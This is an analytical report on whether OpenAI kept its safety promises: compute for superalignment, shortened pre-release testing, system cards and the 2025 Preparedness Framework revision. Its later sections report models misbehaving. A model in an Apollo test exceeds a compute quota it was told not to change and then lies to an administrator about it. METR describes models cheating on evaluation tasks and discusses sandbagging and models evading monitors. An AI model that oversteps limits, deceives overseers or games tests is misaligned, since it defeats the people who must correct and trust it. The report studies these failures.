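| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
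| A fifth of all OpenAI's chips, every year | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

Someone who heard that OpenAI would devote 20 percent of its computing resources to the problem would expect 300 units. On the narrowest reading of the promise, the company has to provide only 20, one-fifteenth as much. By the fourth year it could be devoting less than 1 percent of its compute to the problem and still be keeping the promise on that reading. Most of the gap comes from growth in OpenAI's total compute. If the total stayed at 100 units a year, 20 percent would come to 80 units over the four years, four times the narrow figure.

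The example also helps interpret the 1 to 2 percent that *The New Yorker* reported. The Superalignment team existed for about ten months, so only the first year matters. An even spread would have given the work 5 percent of the total in that year. A share of 1 or 2 percent is too low for that unless OpenAI's total had already grown at least two and a half times, or other teams were using the rest. It fits a plan to leave nearly all the computing to the end, which would technically keep the promise but make little sense for a project with a four-year deadline. Leike had told Filan that he wanted to have a good sense of the right techniques after two years and to be mostly done with the automated researcher after three.

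### Twelve questions and Jason Kwon's reply

U.S. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, all Democrats, and Angus King, an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They cited press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, including one that it had rushed the testing of GPT-4o, and asked him to answer twelve questions by 13 August.

OpenAI first posted several statements on X about its safety committee, its Preparedness Framework and its exit agreements. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) described these as a possible response to the senators. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent the formal reply on 31 July. NDTV (2024) and a Washington Post story reprinted in the Press Herald reported its main points. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), who sent Altman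 their own questions on 8 August, quote several passages from it.

The table lists the questions with Kwon's answers. "Denied" here means that Kwon rejected the suspicion behind a question, since a question is not itself an accusation.

| | What the senators asked | What Kwon answered | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20 percent of its computing resources for AI safety research? By what steps, or if not, what is the percentage? | It continues to uphold the commitment, which applies across the company | Denied; left unanswered on the steps |
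| 2 | Will it confirm that it won't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | It won't, except where the agreement is mutual | Partly answered |
| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as a bar on selling shares? | It has never cancelled vested equity and won't | Partly answered |
| 4 | How can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and how does OpenAI handle them? Have staff raised any about cybersecurity? | Staff can use an anonymous "Integrity Line" | Partly answered |
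| 5 | How does it stop criminals or foreign states from stealing its models and research? | None reported | None |
| 6 | Does it follow the rules against retaliation that it imposes on suppliers, and to whom do its reporting channels report? | Its employee handbook forbids retaliation and allows reports to government | Denied |
| 7 | Does it let independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks | Denied |
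| 8 | Does it plan to involve independent experts in testing and in governance, for example in its safety committee? | It cited the new committee, which was reviewing its processes | Partly answered |
| 9 | Will it commit to giving US government agencies its next foundation model to test before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" on early access | Partly answered |
| 10 | How does it monitor released models, what misuse has it seen, and how big must a problem be for it to notice? | None reported | None |
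| 11 | Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | None reported | None |
| 12 | Can it document how it will meet its voluntary commitments to the White House? | None reported | None |

NDTV, the Post's story, and Warren and Trahan mention no answers to questions 5, 10, 11 and 12. OpenAI may have answered them without anyone reporting it, so those four questions have no label.

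### Kwon's answer on computing power

Kwon told the senators that OpenAI's promise of July 2023 was to put at least a fifth of the computing power it "had secured" into AI safety, spread over several years. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it.

In his letter, Kwon changed the purpose of the compute from aligning superintelligence to AI safety, and the period from four years to several. He kept the word "secured", so a careful reader could tell that the 20 percent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

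Altman repeated the point on X the next day but left that word out, writing that OpenAI was allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Journalists then reported the promise as a share of all OpenAI's computing. NDTV wrote that OpenAI would allocate "20% of its computing resources", and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described Altman's pledge in almost the same words. The senators had also used the phrase "its computing resources" in their question. With the invented numbers above, the journalists' version would require fifteen times as much computing for safety as the narrowest reading of OpenAI's own version.

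Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute together, and that everyone, including people inside the company, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. Stein-Perlman also thought Kwon's wording was misleading about the amount, because the senators had plainly mistaken the promise for a share of OpenAI's current compute and Kwon's restatement, though literally accurate, did not correct them.

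Stein-Perlman later corrected the first of these objections, because OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the team. Stein-Perlman still distinguished that problem from the nearer-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams, and still thought the company had broken the spirit of its promise by refusing the team compute without saying when it would get more. Stein-Perlman also acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to spend any of the compute until 2027 to comply with the letter of the promise.

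The best defence of Kwon starts with a point the correction conceded, that he was right to say the promise was never to one team. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike explained it the same way to Wiblin. The senators had asked about "research on AI safety", and Kwon answered in their terms. The boundary between aligning superintelligence and other safety research is also hard to draw. Leike told Filan that if his team was doing its job well, its methods should help to align GPT-5. With three of the four years left, nobody could prove that OpenAI would miss the promised total.

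This defence supports the phrase "not just to a specific team" but not the claim that the promise always covered safety in general. Leike told Filan that his own group worked on problems that did not exist yet, while other teams had taken over the alignment of current models, which probably involved more than a hundred people. If the compute those people used counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met much of its promise with work it was already doing in July 2023. But Leike had told Wiblin that the commitment was much more than three times what OpenAI had been investing in alignment.

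Kwon also left out evidence that would have made the dispute over interpretation less important. He gave the senators no total for 2023 and no figure for what OpenAI had spent since. He also described no steps the company was taking, although they had asked him to.

### Staff, outside experts and the government

Question 4 was about how staff can raise concerns. According to Warren and Trahan, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had introduced the Integrity Line in March 2024 so that staff could anonymously report worries about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. The two legislators asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board and what became of them. In a more pointed follow-up, the senators had asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman counted this among the important questions that Kwon had ignored. Answering could have been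 awkward, because *The New York Times* had reported a hack of the company earlier that month and the senators cited the article.

OpenAI gave more detail in January 2026, when it published its policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Under the policy, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and certain issues may also go to the audit committee of the board. This helps with the second half of question 6, about who receives the reports, and the answer is mostly the company's own managers. The policy dates the hotline to April 2024, a month later than Kwon did. Kwon's letter had cited a handbook that "expressly prohibits harassment and retaliation" and allows employees to go to government agencies. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment agreements would prevail if the two conflicted. Questions 2 and 3, on non-disparagement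 and share sales, are part of the same dispute over how freely staff can speak.

Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Kwon answered question 7 by saying OpenAI had consulted more than 100 external experts to assess the risks of GPT-4o. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that OpenAI kept outsiders away altogether. But the senators could not learn from the number alone how long the experts had with the model, or whether OpenAI could ignore what they found. Both mattered because the senators' question cited the report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's tests.

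Kwon's mention of the Safety and Security Committee was a weak answer to question 8. The senators had named that committee as a possible place for independent experts, and Altman and his subordinates still held most of its seats. OpenAI came closer to what the senators wanted when it made the committee independent in September.

Altman's post of 1 August relates mainly to question 9, in which the senators asked for a commitment. He wrote that OpenAI had been working with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, on an agreement to "provide early access to our next foundation model". Kwon had written the day before that the company was "moving towards an agreement". Neither man made a commitment, but some coverage treated the agreement as already signed. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reported that OpenAI "will give" the institute early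 access.

The senators wanted agencies to test, review and assess the model before release, while Altman wrote of working together to "push forward the science of AI evaluations". A government tester can advance the science without having any say over a release. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute would have the authority to delay or halt one.

Question 5, on theft, covered the weakness that Saunders would describe to the Senate in September. OpenAI announced tighter limits on internal access about seven weeks after Kwon's letter.

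OpenAI's argument for learning from deployment depends on how large a fault must be before the company notices it. In questions 10 and 11, the senators asked for that threshold, what patterns of misuse OpenAI had seen after its latest releases, and what it had changed as a result. The published assessments they proposed in question 11 would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI had learned from those releases.

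Question 12 concerned the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Kwon did describe one relevant safeguard, a Deployment Safety Board that would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was and how the board decided. They had reason to ask because Microsoft had by then admitted to a Bing test in India that took place before OpenAI's safety board had approved GPT-4. Microsoft had denied this when Kokotajlo described it.

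Members of Congress cannot compel answers to such letters, so an incomplete answer usually leads to another letter. Representative Greg Casar sent a follow-up letter in September 2026 after finding OpenAI's replies about the Hugging Face attack inadequate.

### Another 20 percent

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's new security controls would add an average of 20 percent to the compute required for some aspects of training. OpenAI published this figure in August 2026, and it is easy to confuse with the computing promise. Part of the extra compute goes to AI models that monitor other models during training and testing.

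This is real spending on safety, but it measures something different from the 2023 promise, which was a fifth of a fixed stock of compute for research on controlling systems that did not exist yet. The new figure is what monitoring adds to the cost of some current training work, and the monitoring is meant to contain models OpenAI is already building. It would presumably count towards the promise on Kwon's wide reading, but most of it would not on the reading Leike gave in 2023.

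The four years end in July 2027. To show that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would have to disclose how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which work it counts and how much compute that work has used. The company also aimed to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment by the same date. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if it missed that target, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

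## Whether safety testing was cut short

The five senators wrote to Altman ten days after *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o. The story, dated 12 July 2024, relied on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. According to the Sun Journal's reprint of the story, members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet that date, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

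None of them claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous. Employees expected it to pass the tests, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new rules as an afterthought. Saunders told a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned that February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark concerns earlier launches.

### One week for GPT-4o

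Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team, whom the *Post* did not name, confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He said that was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it".

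OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but conceded that it had compressed the testing schedule. Both statements can be true, because a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

The representative's account of the preparations is the best evidence for the denial. He saw in April that time would be tight and spoke to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, who agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The plan makes the party invitation look less damning, because OpenAI had something it could launch on the day whatever the results. But it only protected the public against dangers that staff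 could recognise within the week. The representative had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Other outsiders had various versions of GPT-4o "for several months" before release, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). These were the external experts whom Kwon cited to the senators, red teamers who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. That is a good answer to anyone who thought outsiders had seen GPT-4o for only a week, but not to the *Post*'s sources, who complained about the framework's own tests for dangerous abilities.

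Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time to the process in future.

### Days where GPT-4 had six months

Nine months later, on 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before. Its eight sources, OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), testers found worrying abilities in GPT-4 only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model OpenAI was about to release that reasons step by step before answering.

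The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI among the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who was testing o3 as saying that testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important". The same person called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

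Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the newspaper that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The company said it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests, and that it had tested its models and reduced the catastrophic risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a few days later, a spokesperson referred it to the revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day. The spokesperson said "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

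The framework was a poor answer to this question because it has no minimum number of days for testing or review. OpenAI denied the charge about thoroughness but only partly answered the one about time. It gave a reason for the shorter schedule without saying how long the schedule now was.

OpenAI's position also changed, from treating a compressed week of testing as a mistake that more time would fix, in July 2024, to arguing by April 2025 that better tools let it test in less time. It never said it had dropped Held's commitment.

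### What a shorter test can miss

Automation can shorten a test without making it worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and a model needs ten minutes for each. One copy of the model running nonstop would take about a week, while a hundred copies would finish in under two hours. The chance of seeing a rare fault also depends on the number of attempts, not the number of days. A fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance of appearing in 3,000.

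A company can also start testing before a model is finished. OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that it had run automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions, then again on the versions it planned to launch. If every earlier version was far below a danger threshold, the last few days of testing only have to confirm that the final version hasn't suddenly become more dangerous. GPT-4's testers had no such series of earlier results, and they presumably had to invent many of their tests. Later models should therefore need less than the six months of testing that GPT-4 got.

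Some safety testing cannot go faster, however many computers a company has. If novices need two weeks in a laboratory to show whether a model helps them, recruiting more novices will not shorten the trial. Getting the best performance out of a model is also slow, because testers have to study its failures before they know what to try next.

Evaluators also have to check the scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for catastrophic risks, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff read all 27 and judged 14 to be real cheating, which cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. They also found seven faulty tasks, and excluding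 those raised the estimate to about 3 hours 28 minutes. These corrections didn't change METR's conclusion that the model was low-risk, but they might have if the model had been closer to a risk threshold.

OpenAI's own results suggest that o3 was fairly close to the High threshold in biology. In April 2025 the company wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp" of that threshold. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, o3 and o4-mini scored above the cutoff for the top fifth of experts with doctorates. Another test was "reaching saturation", meaning that the models scored so high that it would soon be useless for distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Running a saturated test faster doesn't help, because testers need a harder one, which takes time to write. OpenAI said it was investing in harder tests.

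The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached High in any category. That may have been correct, and METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks either. But such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and an underestimate matters more when the model is close to the High threshold. The sources had good reason to want more testing time for o3 than for GPT-4o, which nobody expected to fail. Their word "reckless" is harder to support, because no known harm from o3 has been traced to the short schedule.

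### Tests on earlier checkpoints

The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, and then released a later version. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company had already faced this criticism over o1, the reasoning model it released in full in December 2024. Heidecke said then that OpenAI had tested "near-final" versions and that the later changes were minimal, but admitted, according to The AI Track, that it could have communicated this more clearly.

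Whether it matters that a company tested an earlier version of a model depends on what it changed afterward. Adjusting the model's tone is unlikely to make it better at biology, but another round of reinforcement learning might. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* points out that the o3 released in April 2025 had substantially different benchmark scores from the o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's claim, which was about versions from shortly before a launch, because these two were about four months apart.

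According to METR's diary of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The bug may have made no difference, but METR couldn't know that without rerunning the evaluations, and it had about two days to do so before the preliminary report.

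OpenAI has become clearer about which versions it tests. Its *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that exact figures for the model in use may vary. For o3, OpenAI added the final sweep of launch candidates and gave outside assessors those candidates as well as earlier checkpoints. The sweep largely answers the criticism about checkpoints for automated tests, but it doesn't cover slower work. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, and when outside red teamers looked for unsafe answers about images, OpenAI gave them several checkpoints of each model and pooled the results.

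The sources also complained that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions, trained further to bring out dangerous abilities, only for its older releases. That complaint became part of the argument over the new framework.

### What METR and Apollo could do in the time

METR has written more about its access than any other outside tester. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. These figures fit the newspaper's account reasonably well, since 15 days is longer than the "days" some testers described but far less than six months.

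The card does not give a duration for the tests by Apollo Research, which checks models for deception. In one exercise the card describes, Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, claimed to have stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought the two models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through such scheming, but said that assessing their internal reasoning might reveal more.

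METR similarly said that testing a model only after training lets outsiders give just limited assurances about its safety, and that a robust assurance might require testing during development. An extra month with the finished o3 would not have addressed that concern.

OpenAI gave outsiders more access with GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had produced "a more meaningful evaluation" than with past models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* calls the exercise "a big step forward". METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist about things METR could not see for itself, such as whether training had given the model any reason to hide its abilities.

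The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November took two weeks, and METR did not finish everything it wanted to do, including an exact comparison between its own software for running the model and OpenAI's. It checked only 81 transcripts for sandbagging, a sample it called very limited. METR still concluded that further progress along the existing trend would pose little risk of AI takeover over the next six months, relying partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified.

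By June 2026, the time available was no longer METR's main problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version described as "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) still could not produce a measurement it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

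| Treatment of cheating | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, some of them from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol did not reach Critical in self-improvement. It also said that no ordinary pre-release test could settle whether training makes models behave better or only makes them better at evading the monitors. Answering that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. The embedded assessments that began in November 2026 give outsiders some such access.

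Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, had ranked the priorities the same way when the *Financial Times* story came out, telling the trade press that more time to investigate AI systems was important, but that real access for outsiders was "even more important".

These testers write under contract. OpenAI published extracts from the agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and says it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR says it changed no conclusion or tone in response to these reviews, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR's reports are good evidence of the problems they describe, but the lack of a complaint about time in a report is weaker evidence that the testers had enough.

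OpenAI took longer over its riskiest model, GPT-6 Astra. Its staff had more than three weeks before launch after the first warning that the model might be Critical for cyberattack. But the pressure on schedules is likely to grow. Fortune reported that September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. These agents can speed up automated tests, but they can't do much to shorten a laboratory trial or the time an outside tester needs to understand an unfamiliar model.

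### Late and missing system cards

A company can also save time by publishing its safety report late, or not at all. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its safety report, called a system card, weeks later. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card.

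For *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to explain its policy. A spokesperson cited passages in the new framework that focus on severe harm and on releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new danger threshold. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritize testing models more powerful than the industry's best. This makes sense, because if stronger models have stayed below a threshold for helping with biological weapons, a weaker one is very unlikely to cross it, and testers' time is better spent elsewhere.

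But in the o3 card, OpenAI also reported how often the models refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards and invented facts. A model can be well behind the frontier in biology and still do worse than its predecessor on these measures.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The comparison favoured GPT-4o, because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model, and OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. Results improved when the testers rewrote the instructions from scratch using OpenAI's guidance, but this took four to five hours. Many businesses would have moved their old instructions to the new model, and a system card could have warned them.

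OpenAI acknowledged that it had not published a system card for GPT-4.1 but said it did not owe one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That defence does not cover the late report on deep research, in which OpenAI described the product as a frontier model. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish its safety evaluations when it launched frontier models.

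A month later, on 14 May 2025, OpenAI partly closed the gap by opening a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with results on matters such as harmful content and invented facts. It promised to update the site between launches. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* notes that GPT-4.1 was among the models covered. The hub contains only some of OpenAI's results, which the company selects.

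In 2025 OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as a frontier model. California's SB 53 now defines the term by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company can no longer avoid the required report by calling a very large model ordinary. The law still doesn't require a report for a model trained with less computing power, however capable it is.

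## Whether the 2025 revision weakened the framework

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* story about shrinking test times. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" them, and clearer guidance on how it tests models and governs its safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others thought OpenAI was loosening its rules.

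### The case for rewriting it

OpenAI's main reason for the revision was that it expected its models to become dangerous soon. It wrote that even its most advanced models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. Once that changed, it expected safety to depend on protections it still had to design.

The basic rule for releasing a model changed too. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each danger low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. The 2025 version has no low or medium level. OpenAI now rates only the model's abilities, then asks whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

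Goldman and Kahn described this as a new willingness to release "high risk" models. But the 2023 rule already allowed OpenAI to release a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought the rating down to medium, for example by restricting it to trusted customers. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, called the new wording a large retreat from the old commitments but concluded that it made no functional difference.

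OpenAI did improve how it checks safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, it would rerun its dangerous-ability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model that refused every question would score badly and look safe, even if a user could get the answers by rephrasing the questions. OpenAI called this method "flawed" in the 2025 change log and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the old method was inadequate. But he pointed out that the new standard, "sufficiently minimize," could describe the right response to any danger, and that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be. The old target of "medium" was at least defined in a table. OpenAI's claim that it strengthened its requirements is therefore fair about the method but not about the standard.

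The 2025 revision moved the danger thresholds in both directions. In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires this only in many well-defended critical systems, so a model can reach the threshold more easily and the strictest rules apply earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it could do this across many well-protected systems. That finding might not have been enough under the 2023 wording, although under both versions a model can also reach Critical through new kinds of attack.

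The threshold for self-improvement became harder to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model counted as critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, and OpenAI gave the example of finding a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. By thezvi's calculation, at least three new generations of models could appear before OpenAI confirmed that pace.

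### If a rival goes first

The most quoted line in the announcement concerned competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It attached four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
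- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". OpenAI had anticipated Tegmark's objection and wrote that it included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

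There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival publishes a model that anyone can download and that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, OpenAI protects hardly anyone by continuing to block the same questions. An attacker will use the other model, while biologists with legitimate questions still won't get answers from OpenAI's. The argument is much weaker if the rival's model is less capable, or runs only on the rival's servers and could be shut down. Then a relaxed OpenAI model would add a new danger, or prolong an old one after the rival had withdrawn its model. thezvi, who partly approved of the clause, warned that a company could easily misuse it when the reckless competitor was well behind.

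The fourth condition protects less than OpenAI suggested. Suppose OpenAI and a second company score nine out of ten for their safeguards, and a third company that scores two releases a dangerous model. OpenAI could drop to three and still meet the condition, because its safeguards would be more protective than the third company's. The second company could do the same if it had the same clause, leaving both close to the level of the least careful company. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition.

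OpenAI would also verify the other three itself, since the framework gives no outsider a role in the decision. Much of the evidence about a rival's safeguards is private, so OpenAI might have to judge them from what the rival chose to publish. thezvi wanted OpenAI to name the other company and have a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's protections included everything that company did and more. The outside groups that began OpenAI's embedded assessments in November 2026 could check OpenAI's own safeguards, but those assessments would not cover a competitor's.

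Stein-Perlman also approved of the clause but did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. Stein-Perlman thought the promise to announce any change was better than nothing and might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

Critics paid less attention to another passage, in the rules for ordinary releases. It requires the Safety Advisory Group, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds. The four conditions don't apply to that decision, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards partly because of what a competitor had released, without invoking the clause or telling anyone.

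OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. It must announce any adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has not, at least not openly. With Astra, it required stronger safeguards instead. OpenAI has partly answered its critics on this point by explaining how it would avoid a race to the bottom, but it has not explained why anyone should rely on its own word that the conditions had been met.

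### Why persuasion came off the list

In 2023 persuasion was one of four dangers OpenAI tracked, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model rated medium could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One rated high could match "a country-wide change agent" and affect elections, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's sample tests included checking whether a chatbot posing as a friend changed people's political views more than a real person did, and whether a model could write a phishing email that fooled employees.

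OpenAI openly removed the persuasion category, explaining that the framework was for a specific kind of severe harm and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It added that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, as well as limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also cited its work on standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content.

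Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights AI fakes, called "downgrading deception" a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. His wording was a little too broad, because the framework kept deception of a model's own supervisors as one of its Research Categories. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that persuasion could be dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments.

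Others thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion from the framework. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to measure before release and harder to define than help with a chemical weapon. Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal, though still somewhat worried about manipulation. Persuasion isn't always harmful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

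OpenAI did not apply its five criteria to persuasion one by one. Removing persuasion makes sense at the medium level, because mediocre propaganda was cheap in 2021 and rarely kills thousands of people. But OpenAI had described the critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a weapon would surely cause severe harm, and nobody had one in 2021. Measuring it would be hard, but OpenAI had drafted tests. The last criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and thezvi argued that persuasion could meet it because people whom a model had persuaded might not want to undo the result, and the model could persuade them that it was harmless.

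OpenAI's reply was partial because it did not explain why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories. The revision created these for dangers that fail the test for Tracked Categories, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there with a promise of further study. Even if persuasion fails the same test, OpenAI could have put it there too.

The alternatives also do not replace the tests that the revision removed. Investigators can catch a campaign that runs hundreds of fake accounts because it leaves traces in the company's logs, but they are less likely to notice a model that slowly talks one lonely user into something. The old tests would have measured a model's persuasive power before release, while under the new arrangement the company mostly responds after someone has misused the model.

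### Steven Adler and the fine-tuned models

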